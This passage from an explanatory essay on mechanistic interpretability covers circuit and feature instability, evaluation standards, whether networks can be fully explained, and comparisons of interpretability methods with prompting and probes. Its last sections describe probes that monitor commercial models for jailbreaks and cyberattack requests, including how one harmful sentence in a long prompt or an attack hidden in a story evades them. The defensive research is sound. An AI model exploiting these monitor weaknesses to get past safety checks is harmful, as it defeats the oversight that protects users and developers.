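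Chen and colleagues reply that even this core can be avoided. They reduced it to three connections that scored 86.7%, then split the task in two according to the order of the names. For each half, they found small circuits that worked well without any of the three. On the whole task, however, removing the three from circuits they had already found cut the average score to 52.3%, and a new search that banned the three found no circuit that scored above 80%. Whether a connection is indispensable therefore depends partly on how researchers define the task. Chen and colleagues regard each circuit as one real way the model can produce the behaviour, and object only to calling it *the* mechanism.

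Stricter requirements for explanations may partly solve this problem. In one comparison by Chen and colleagues, which used a method called edge pruning, circuits from different runs overlapped by at least 34% if they had to reproduce the model's scores for every possible next word, but by as little as 6% if they only had to get the name right. The researchers suspect that the stricter requirement mainly preserves connections that have little to do with the task. A more hopeful reading is that requiring more of an explanation rules out more of the alternatives, which would also fit the result with several logic gates. In both cases, more than one explanation remained.

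### Different features from a different starting point

Training an SAE begins with random numbers, and a setting called the seed determines which ones. If SAEs recovered the features a model really uses, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same text in the same order for both and changed only the seed.

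The researchers paired each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Of roughly 32,000 features, 42% were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% of about 131,000 features were shared. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

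Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active. The most similar feature in the other SAE responded to stray characters inside longer words. A researcher who trains only one SAE will therefore miss some interpretable features.

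The size of the SAE also affects which features it contains. Barez and colleagues describe how a "bank" feature in a small SAE can split into "investment bank" and "river bank" in a larger one, which may be an improvement. It is less helpful when a specific feature activates in place of a general one. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may stay inactive on "short" because a separate "short" feature is active. Anyone who uses the general feature as a detector will miss those cases without knowing it.

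How much SAEs agree depends partly on their design. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs trained with a penalty on total feature strength than between those that keep only the k strongest features. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs for GPT-2 had reported more than 90% agreement. Longer training also increased agreement, but larger SAEs agreed less. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but that nobody should treat its features as a complete list of those the model "truly" uses.

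Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer the best reply so far in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Across many seeds, models and SAE designs, they found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next word. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial details of the text. They can also differ between two SAEs because each SAE describes the same small region of the activations using different directions. Similarly, one map might give positions by distance north and east and another by distance northeast and northwest, and both could locate every street.

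This is reassuring for anyone who wants to know how a model usually works, but less so for an auditor looking for one rare behaviour, because the feature she needs may be one of those that hardly matter on ordinary text.

### The same sentence in other words

Ladner and Althoff kept the SAE or transcoder fixed and reworded the input. They used models from five families: GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a small version of Qwen. In a minor rewording, they replaced one content word with a synonym from a standard dictionary. In a medium one, they replaced every content word before the word they were studying. In a major one, a language model rephrased the sentence but kept that word.

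For each version, they took the 20 most active features and compared them with the original 20 using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features the two sets share divided by the number of distinct features across both. Two sets of 20 that share 12 features contain 28 distinct features, so their index is 12/28, or 0.43. The 4.1% overlap between the GPT-2 circuits is also a Jaccard index. The table gives the average over each model's layers.

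| Model and tool | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
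| Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An index of 0.79 means about 18 of the 20 features stayed the same, 0.37 means about 11, and 0.13 means about 5. Neither tool was consistently more stable. GPT-2's transcoder was much more stable than its SAE, but Gemma 2's SAE was more stable than its transcoder.

Ladner and Althoff searched for the rewordings that changed the features most, so a nurse who happens to choose another word would probably cause less disruption. Their search may also have missed even worse cases. They also report that GPT-2's own next-token prediction changed for 21% of the minor rewordings. A faithful explanation should change when the computation does, so the table doesn't separate the instability of the explanations from that of the model. It would be easier to interpret if it covered only rewordings that left the prediction the same.

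The researchers also measured faithfulness more directly, by how far an SAE's reconstruction could differ from the real activation. They used mathematical verification to prove an upper limit on this error for every input in a range around a sentence, including reworded versions of it. When they retrained the SAE for GPT-2's sixth layer to keep the limit low, the limit fell by about 90%, and the SAE also used fewer features at a time.

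Even then, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would survive every rewording in the range. That is a minimum, so more may survive. They attribute the remaining instability to GPT-2 itself, which is reasonable given the 21% but hard to confirm from these experiments. They have shown that researchers can train for faithfulness. But the method works on one layer at a time, and an SAE that reconstructs activations accurately may still lack a feature for the concept someone is looking for.

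### What researchers should have to show

Barez and colleagues propose that researchers test every mechanistic explanation on five dimensions and report all the results, including the unfavourable ones.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match what happens when someone changes those parts? | Correlation between the scores and the measured effects |
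| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the named parts account for? | Share of performance that remains when reconstructions replace the real activations |
| Stability | Does the finding survive new seeds, settings and wordings? | Overlap between the features found with different seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? | Performance lost without the parts, and performance kept with only those parts |
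| Human interpretability | Can people understand the explanation and use it? | Correct predictions about the model with the explanation, minus those without it |

The survey recommends comparing each result with simple alternatives, such as a random set of parts of the same size, because removing any thousand connections might damage a model somewhat. It also reports that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. The survey doesn't say how high a score should be on any dimension, and it acknowledges that thresholds may be arbitrary and that the full set of tests could require too many resources for large studies.

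Even good scores leave open what a researcher may conclude from them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, take up this question with the help of neuroscience, where people have made similar mistakes for longer. Their starting point is that every result depends partly on how someone measured it. They then set out five principles, which are easiest to follow with the triage network's supposed "dental problem" feature:

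- The choice to look for a feature, rather than a neuron or a circuit, is itself a hypothesis that needs testing.
- Information that a probe finds in the activations, such as signs of a dental problem, may still go unused.
- If changing the feature changes the rating, the feature matters, but its job is still unknown. It might stand for any pain without other symptoms.
- Once researchers know what several parts do, they still have to find out how those parts depend on one another.
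- Finally, they should check which parts of the account hold for other inputs, seeds or models, and revise the original hypothesis if necessary.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the third principle with zebra finches, which can't sing normally right after scientists silence a certain brain region, but recover after permanent damage to it. The sudden silencing also disrupts other regions, so its effect doesn't show what the silenced region does. Language models pose a similar problem, because later parts of the model can partly compensate when researchers disable an attention head.

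The last principle suggests handling rival explanations by looking for what they have in common. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models solve a task in the same way, without having to describe how either model solves it. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't seem to matter for the task. If a model's internal representations are at least as similar to the other model's as to those of its own variants, they conclude that the two models work alike.

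They first tried this on 600 small transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They knew which of six methods each model used. Pairs of models that sorted the list in different ways had an average similarity score of 0.43, compared with 0.01 when one model sorted and the other counted. On the task with John and Mary, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. An engineer might therefore be able to study a small model and check whether the findings apply to a larger one. The method assumes that researchers can tell which parts are irrelevant, an assumption that is harder to defend if a task has many working circuits.

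### When a failure should change a decision

A false description of the network's computation misleads anyone who acts on it. If a diagram wrongly shows dental records as the cause of a mistake, and the triage developer adds dental records to fix it, the next version will make the same mistake.

Having many valid explanations is often harmless. The two methods for XOR agree on every possible input, so a person who only uses the network has no reason to care which it follows. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. They also allow for a pragmatic view, in which an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. If every plausible circuit for the triage rating runs through jaw pain, the developer should collect the same new cases whichever circuit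 he believes. Several partial explanations can also be true together, as the five answers about the patient's rating were.

The choice matters more when someone wants to remove a behaviour or prove that it is absent. A developer who disables one circuit may leave another that can produce the same behaviour. An auditor who finds no feature for the patient's sex in one SAE can't conclude that the network doesn't use it, because a different seed might have produced such a feature. She would do better to train a probe for that property and then test whether changing it affects the rating. Barez and colleagues suggest that methods trained on labelled examples may be more reliable when the concept is known in advance. Rival explanations are also a serious problem for predicting how a network will handle unfamiliar inputs, the use that Kästner and Crook care about most, because two circuits that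 give the same output on every test sentence may differ on a new one.

Sensitivity to wording matters most to people who judge one case at a time. Ladner and Althoff give the example of a safety reviewer who blocks a request because its features point to growing a pathogen, but allows a reworded version because its features point to workplace culture. The patient is in a better position because the hospital can check what she learned about her sweating by running the corrected record through the model, whichever circuit produced the rating.

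Whether a network has one true set of features is mainly a question for theorists. Practitioners can leave it open if they check that their conclusions don't depend on the answer. The triage developer could train three SAEs with different seeds and act only on features that appear in all of them. This would require two extra training runs, and he would probably miss some real features.

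## Could a whole network be explained in terms a person can follow?

If three SAEs agreed on a feature, the triage developer would have good reason to act on it, but he would still know very little about the rest of the network. Many mechanistic researchers have hoped to describe a whole network the way a programmer can describe software. With such a description, an auditor could work out how the triage system would treat a new kind of patient. Critics doubt that any description could be complete and still short enough to follow. In October 2026, a researcher who had once been pessimistic argued that networks are much easier to read than the field had assumed.

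### The compression argument

Hendrycks and Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), make the critics' case. It has roughly these steps:

1. A large network performs well because it handles a great many cases that no simple rule covers.
2. An explanation that a person can follow has to be vastly shorter than the network.
3. Shortening keeps the general patterns and loses many of the exceptions.
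4. Risks often arise in the exceptions.
5. So an explanation that a person can follow will tend to leave out much of what matters for safety.

An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so the paragraph is at least a billion times smaller. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built something far simpler instead. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who similarly said that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved that problem ages ago.

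In the triage case, the rule "jaw pain without other signs means low urgency" might describe nearly all of the network's ratings for jaw pain. It wouldn't show that the network rates jaw pain differently in the few patients who also take a certain heart drug. An auditor could read pages of such rules and still miss the one combination that leads to a patient's death.

This is a serious problem for complete explanations, but most of the people asking about the 58-year-old woman's rating didn't want one. The hospital's engineer needed a single sentence about a box on a form. The account of InceptionV1's curve detector could be short because researchers were asking only about curves. How long an explanation has to be depends on the question as well as the network, and a question about one behaviour or failure can have a short, accurate answer. The auditor has a harder task because she wants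 to know about exceptions that nobody has found yet, so she can't ask about them one at a time.

Some dangerous faults are general patterns rather than exceptions. The triage network classifies jaw pain as a dental problem, for example, which affects a whole class of patients, and even a crude summary of the network would expose this.

The argument also applies to the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, which is to work from the top down, as meteorologists study weather systems rather than single molecules. Their example is representation engineering, which finds patterns across many neurons for a property such as honesty and uses them to steer the network. But a single measure of honesty also leaves out detail. They could fairly reply that engineers can measure and correct a property without explaining it, but someone would still have to show that the correction works in rare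 cases.

### The field's record

Hendrycks and Hiscott think that experience supports their argument. They go through several lines of research that began with excitement and ended in doubt:

- From 2015, researchers generated images that strongly excited single neurons. Some neurons seemed to respond to one neat thing, such as whiskers, but many responded to several unrelated things.
- In 2020, researchers found that some heat maps barely changed when they set layers of the model to random values, so the maps can't have shown much about what the model had learned.
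- In 2021, researchers found a clear theme in the sentences that most excited one neuron in BERT, a language model. The theme vanished when they used a different collection of text.
- In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months on a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The parts they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

SAEs are the last item on the list, included because Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving them lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns from all this work as "roughly nonexistent".

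That is too harsh. Heat maps aren't a mechanistic method in the sense used here, and the Chinchilla team did find parts involved in the task, even if there were others. The list also leaves out attribution graphs. Still, the BERT and Chinchilla cases are what we would expect from the compression argument, since both explanations fitted the examples researchers had studied and failed on others. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, had also come to think by 2025 that a full understanding of large networks was unlikely.

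### The cat and car neuron

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) disputes the evidence that made many researchers pessimistic, some of which he helped produce. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company with an obvious interest in the answer.

The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers cited as proof that networks pack unrelated things into one neuron. When Cammarata looked at the same images, he noticed that both contain a V shape. This wouldn't mean much by itself, because a clever person can find a theme in almost any list. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, the writer Dean Ball invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, all of which Italy produces. But the V shape also fits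 the neuron's response to other images. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that V-shaped flames activate it and round shapes inhibit it.

Cammarata has since qualified the claim slightly. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, whose common feature is the V shape.

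Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019 and used to introduce superposition. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, as if the network were storing it there for later neurons to recover. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He knows of no other published circuit that seems to store and recover a feature this way.

Cammarata's positive evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1 with later design improvements. He kept the size and training data the same, and the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99% or more. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition made neurons hard to interpret, those in the smaller networks should have mixed more unrelated things. He found that they were only less specific, so that one neuron responded to cars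 in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. This is good evidence about one family of image models, if other researchers can reproduce it and agree with his judgements of what is interpretable.

Some neurons still have functions that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new functions from its old ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who examined the neuron only after training might well call it a random mixture.

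### What the percentages count

Language models had looked even less promising. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the median neuron in a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata reports very different results for Qwen3-32B, a much larger and newer model. Neurons in such models can take strongly negative or strongly positive values, and he counts the two directions, or "poles", separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

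He calls the audits behind these figures preliminary and warns that the exact share depends on what counts as one job. It also depends on how many weak activations are counted. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or three.

A second comparison, on GPT-2 XL, has attracted more attention. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons interpretable, by what he calls its most generous measure. Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. The sample is large enough, with a sampling error of only about four percentage points either way, but the comparison is flawed because the two figures measure different things.

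The 1.7% and 70% figures measure different things. In the 2023 project, a language model wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. The 1.7% counts only neurons for which those predictions were good enough. The newer 70% figure counts neurons with one main meaning, which can include neurons whose activity no one could predict from a short description. The AI tools also improved a great deal in the meantime, which surely explains some of the rise, but we can't tell how much from these two numbers. On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about people who compare the 1.7% with the 90%, which doesn't even come from the same model.

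A later study from Goodfire is closer to the stricter test. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents run experiments on neurons in another Qwen model and write descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the alternative was random text, which is easy to tell from a passage about, say, Colorado.

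Their simulation test is more informative. The researchers disabled a neuron, which made the model worse, and then put back the activity that a model had simulated from the neuron's description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone, though only where the neuron was strongly active. The descriptions evidently contain information about what the neurons do, but they miss a fair amount.

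### What a main job leaves out

Nanda found Cammarata's essay interesting, but according to IBTimes UK he didn't think it changed the overall picture much. He thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and several of the examples still look like mixtures to him.

His other doubt would remain even if the definition were perfect. Knowing some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee knowing all of it, and neurons also act in combination. In a deliberately silly example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, but neither neuron's description would hint at the plan.

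Research at other organisations partly supports Cammarata on single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE features. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a November 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

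They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it. But a list of single neurons wouldn't contain the fact, so someone would have to work out which entries belong together.

The compression argument is about rare cases, where the new evidence is weaker. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every run, and the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. That suggests a description can ignore most weak activations when the text is ordinary. But an average can hide a large error on one input in ten thousand, and Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about such inputs. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated functions, and describe a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "tornado" mode.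 An auditor who read only the label "Colorado" would not expect the neuron to have anything to do with tornadoes.

### Three million words, and then the connections

If researchers could accurately describe each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons in ten words, the catalogue would contain 3,072,000 words. At 250 words a minute, it would take about 205 hours to read, or five full working weeks. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and current frontier models have millions of neurons.

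The catalogue would still omit how neurons affect one another. The 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion possible pairs. If only one pair in a thousand mattered, and each took ten words to describe, the connections would add about 470 million words. Groups of three or more neurons and the attention heads would add still more.

Cammarata, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, compares mapping a whole network to solving a jigsaw puzzle, in which every piece already in place limits where the others can go. He argues that this might even be easier than picking out only the parts that bear on something vague like deception. AI agents would do most of the mapping. He calls the last step of his argument, that mapping the whole network might be most of what the field needs, "highly speculative".

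An older doubt is whether a catalogue could ever be complete. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* examines the view that a large enough list of features would fully describe a model, and argues that many of a model's basic variables might not correspond to concepts people find interpretable. Cammarata's figures suggest this is less of a problem for neurons than it once seemed, but they still include 2% to 4% of poles that nobody yet understands, which would be a lot of gaps in a frontier model.

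### Letting software read the catalogue

People could search the three million words instead of reading them all. The triage auditor, for example, could use a program to find every neuron whose description mentions pregnancy, then have an engineer change each neuron's activity and see whether the ratings change.

In early work, software has found relevant entries in a catalogue of neuron descriptions without a person reading the catalogue. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used either an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based partly on their written descriptions. The chosen neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but generally less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

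This solves the problem of length, which is a large part of the objection, but it doesn't help with exceptions that the descriptions leave out. Shone and Dunlap show a neuron in a Llama model that adds the name "John" in two unrelated settings, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description doesn't mention John, so a search for the name would miss it. A search may also miss a harmful combination of neurons if each one's description is innocent.

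Descriptions also depend on the text researchers used to write them. A description can fit one collection of text and fail on another, as BERT's misleading neuron shows. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the Goodfire work but points out that the field's original purpose was partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tested.

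A better program would use the catalogue to find neurons likely to be relevant to each question, then run new experiments on the network and report the results. Its report would have to be short, so the auditor would have to rely on the program's choice of what to include. She could check particular claims, for instance by having someone rerun an experiment, but not whether the report left out something important. The compression argument therefore still applies to any assurance that the network is safe in general.

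### Training networks with fewer connections

Another way to get a shorter description is to train a network with fewer connections. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*. They forced most of the weights to be zero during training, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A zero weight is the same as no connection, so each neuron could depend on only a few others.

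The fewer inputs each neuron has, the fewer paths a person has to follow when tracing a calculation backwards. If every neuron takes input from 1,000 others, a billion paths (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000) lead back through three layers, compared with 64 if each takes input from four.

The researchers trained their models on Python code and gave them simple tasks. In one, the model had to close quoted text with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. To find the circuit, they removed as many parts as they could while the model still did the task. What remained was small enough to explain in full. One early neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. The circuit worked with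 the rest of the model removed, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. Across their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same overall prediction error.

For a network of a given size, removing more connections made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. Larger networks gave a better combination of ability and simplicity, but the researchers couldn't yet keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, compared with about 1.5 billion weights in GPT-2 XL. They also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one to explain the ordinary one, with results they call preliminary.

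Hendrycks and Hiscott would probably expect this kind of loss, since a network with fewer connections has less room for exceptions. Even here, the researchers explained single tasks, not whole models. At ten words per connection, a sparse network with ten million connections would need a 100-million-word description. The method is already attractive for a developer who wants to understand one behaviour thoroughly and can accept a weaker or much more expensive model.

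## Do mechanistic methods help engineers more than simpler tools do?

Developers will want to know what they can do with a model that is easier to interpret before they accept one that is weaker or more expensive. Critics of mechanistic interpretability suggest comparing methods that look inside the model with prompting, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or an ordinary classifier. The comparison would use a task that engineers already have, such as blocking harmful requests or making a chatbot bring up a topic, and would give each method equal effort. Orgad and colleagues include this comparison in their checklist for the field. They also want a method to keep working when the setting changes and to leave the model's other abilities intact.

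Many papers don't compare mechanistic methods with simpler tools. Orgad and colleagues partly blame incentives, since conferences accept papers for a new method alone and reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". It is also hard to give both approaches equal effort, because effort includes experts' time. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that software can now find circuits fairly efficiently, but people still do most of the work of explaining them. They tested language-model agents on that work, using 84 small circuits whose correct explanations they knew. The best agent worked out what the whole circuit did in 83% of cases, but no agent averaged above 0.59 out of 1 for its descriptions of individual parts. The stronger agents usually had reasonable ideas but failed to test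 them properly, so an engineer who wants a circuit explained should still allow for a specialist's time.

### Steering and detection in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison. It tested each method on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, using 500 concepts sampled from the labels of existing SAE features. The detection task was to identify whether a passage contained a concept, and the steering task was to make the model include the concept in its answer to an ordinary instruction.

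A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well by making the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge regardless of what the user asked.

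The simplest of the internal methods is called difference in means. Researchers average the activations for passages with the concept and subtract the average for passages without it:

direction = mean(with concept) − mean(without concept)

To detect the concept, they multiply a new activation by this direction, number by number, and add up the products. They use the same direction for steering. Each concept had 144 training examples, which language models could generate for less than a cent in total.

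The table gives average results. The detection score is the chance that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by training only a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1 is the researchers' own method, which learns one direction for both tasks.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
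| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Prompting easily won the steering task. On the detection task, the simplest ways of reading activations did slightly better than asking a language model about the passage. An SAE feature did far worse than counting words when it was chosen by its label, and about as well when it was chosen using labelled examples. (Counting words may look better here than it would elsewhere, since language models wrote the passages and such text has statistical quirks.) The results therefore count more against SAEs than against the general idea of looking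 inside a model.

Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor results partly to the automated labels for their features, which tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas. If a label is wrong, the SAE gets a low score for failing to produce a concept its feature never represented.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this excuse in *Steering LLMs?*. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, through the larger Gemma model and looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball". They kept only the best matches, used the tags as the new labels, and repeated the steering test. On several of the sites, SAE features now scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting still scored higher.

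This shows that bad labels caused some of the earlier failure, but not that SAEs now match fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench instead of fine-tuning a model on their own concepts. Prompting also did better on the new concepts than on the old ones, which suggests that the new ones were easier, so LoRA would probably have improved too. Their selection also favours SAEs, because they began with features that had a good match, whereas an engineer begins with a concept and may find no feature that fits it.

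They suggest that comparing against prompting may be unfair, since companies train these models to follow instructions. An engineer has no reason to care about that. She might care that users can sometimes get a model to ignore its instructions, but AxBench doesn't test how well prompting holds up against such users, because it uses only ordinary requests. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering with SAE features as "controlled damage" to the model, and see more use for it in research than in products.

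### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a practical task on which SAEs would outperform simpler tools, and described the work in an informal report in March 2025. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's safety training. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe trained on raw activations can pick up coincidental patterns in its training data, while a detector built from a few meaningful features might rely only on signs of harmful intent.

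The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, for example because the user wanted a nasty sentence repeated in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on these. A detector based on a single SAE feature couldn't learn even the training prompts. With about 20 features, the SAE detector learned them and did well on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had expected the SAE detector to do best.

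Further training the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, instead of the original, also did worse, so the SAE had apparently discarded some information the task needed. These results were one reason DeepMind decided to give SAEs lower priority.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with ordinary classifiers on a range of datasets. They point out that earlier papers in favour of SAEs each studied a single example in detail, with rival methods of varying quality. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but an engineer can't know in advance which ones, so the researchers also tested whether adding SAE probes to a toolbox of other classifiers would help. They report that no combination they designed with SAEs consistently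 beat the combinations without them.

*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the project, reports that the researchers were repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs", which disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative. They had wanted SAEs to perform better, which makes the negative result more believable. Their experience is also a reason to be wary of any reported success that lacks a comparison with a strong alternative.

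### Probes in a commercial product

While SAEs disappointed, linear probes did so well in these experiments that Smith and colleagues recommended them for monitoring commercial models. Probes are cheap because they use activations the model computes anyway. The usual alternative, a second language model that reads every request, can double the cost of running the service.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini, its main language model. Researchers led by Cunningham at Anthropic, whose papers Kramár and colleagues cite, also found probes a promising and inexpensive way to detect misuse and jailbreaks.

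The near-perfect scores of 2025 dropped on realistic requests. A standard linear probe scores every token and averages the results, which fails if someone hides one harmful sentence in a very long prompt. Suppose that sentence's ten tokens score 5 and the other 899,990 score −1. The average is −0.9999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe takes a weighted average over only ten tokens at a time and reports the highest result, which in this example is 5.

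Taking the highest score also risks false alarms, because a prompt of a million tokens offers many chances for one. One design tested caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones, compared with 1.2% for the preferred probe.

The table compares two probes with two versions of Gemini instructed to look for attacks. The overall error combines false alarms and missed attacks across all the test sets, with false alarms on everyday requests counting ten times as much as missed attacks. The last column covers attacks that another language model had hidden inside stories.

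| Detector | Overall error | Missed: short prompts | Missed: very long prompts | Missed: attacks hidden in a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% |
| Preferred probe | 2.64% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.71% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 41.76% |
| Standard linear probe | 6.18% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% |

The preferred probe performed nearly as well as Flash overall and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. In the cheapest arrangement that performed well, the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of requests, to Flash. This combination had a lower error than either detector alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide.

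Neither detector is safe against an attacker who can keep trying, since the attacker needs only one success. The probe missed twice as many of the hidden attacks as Flash did, and every method the researchers tried let through at least 1% of attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks.

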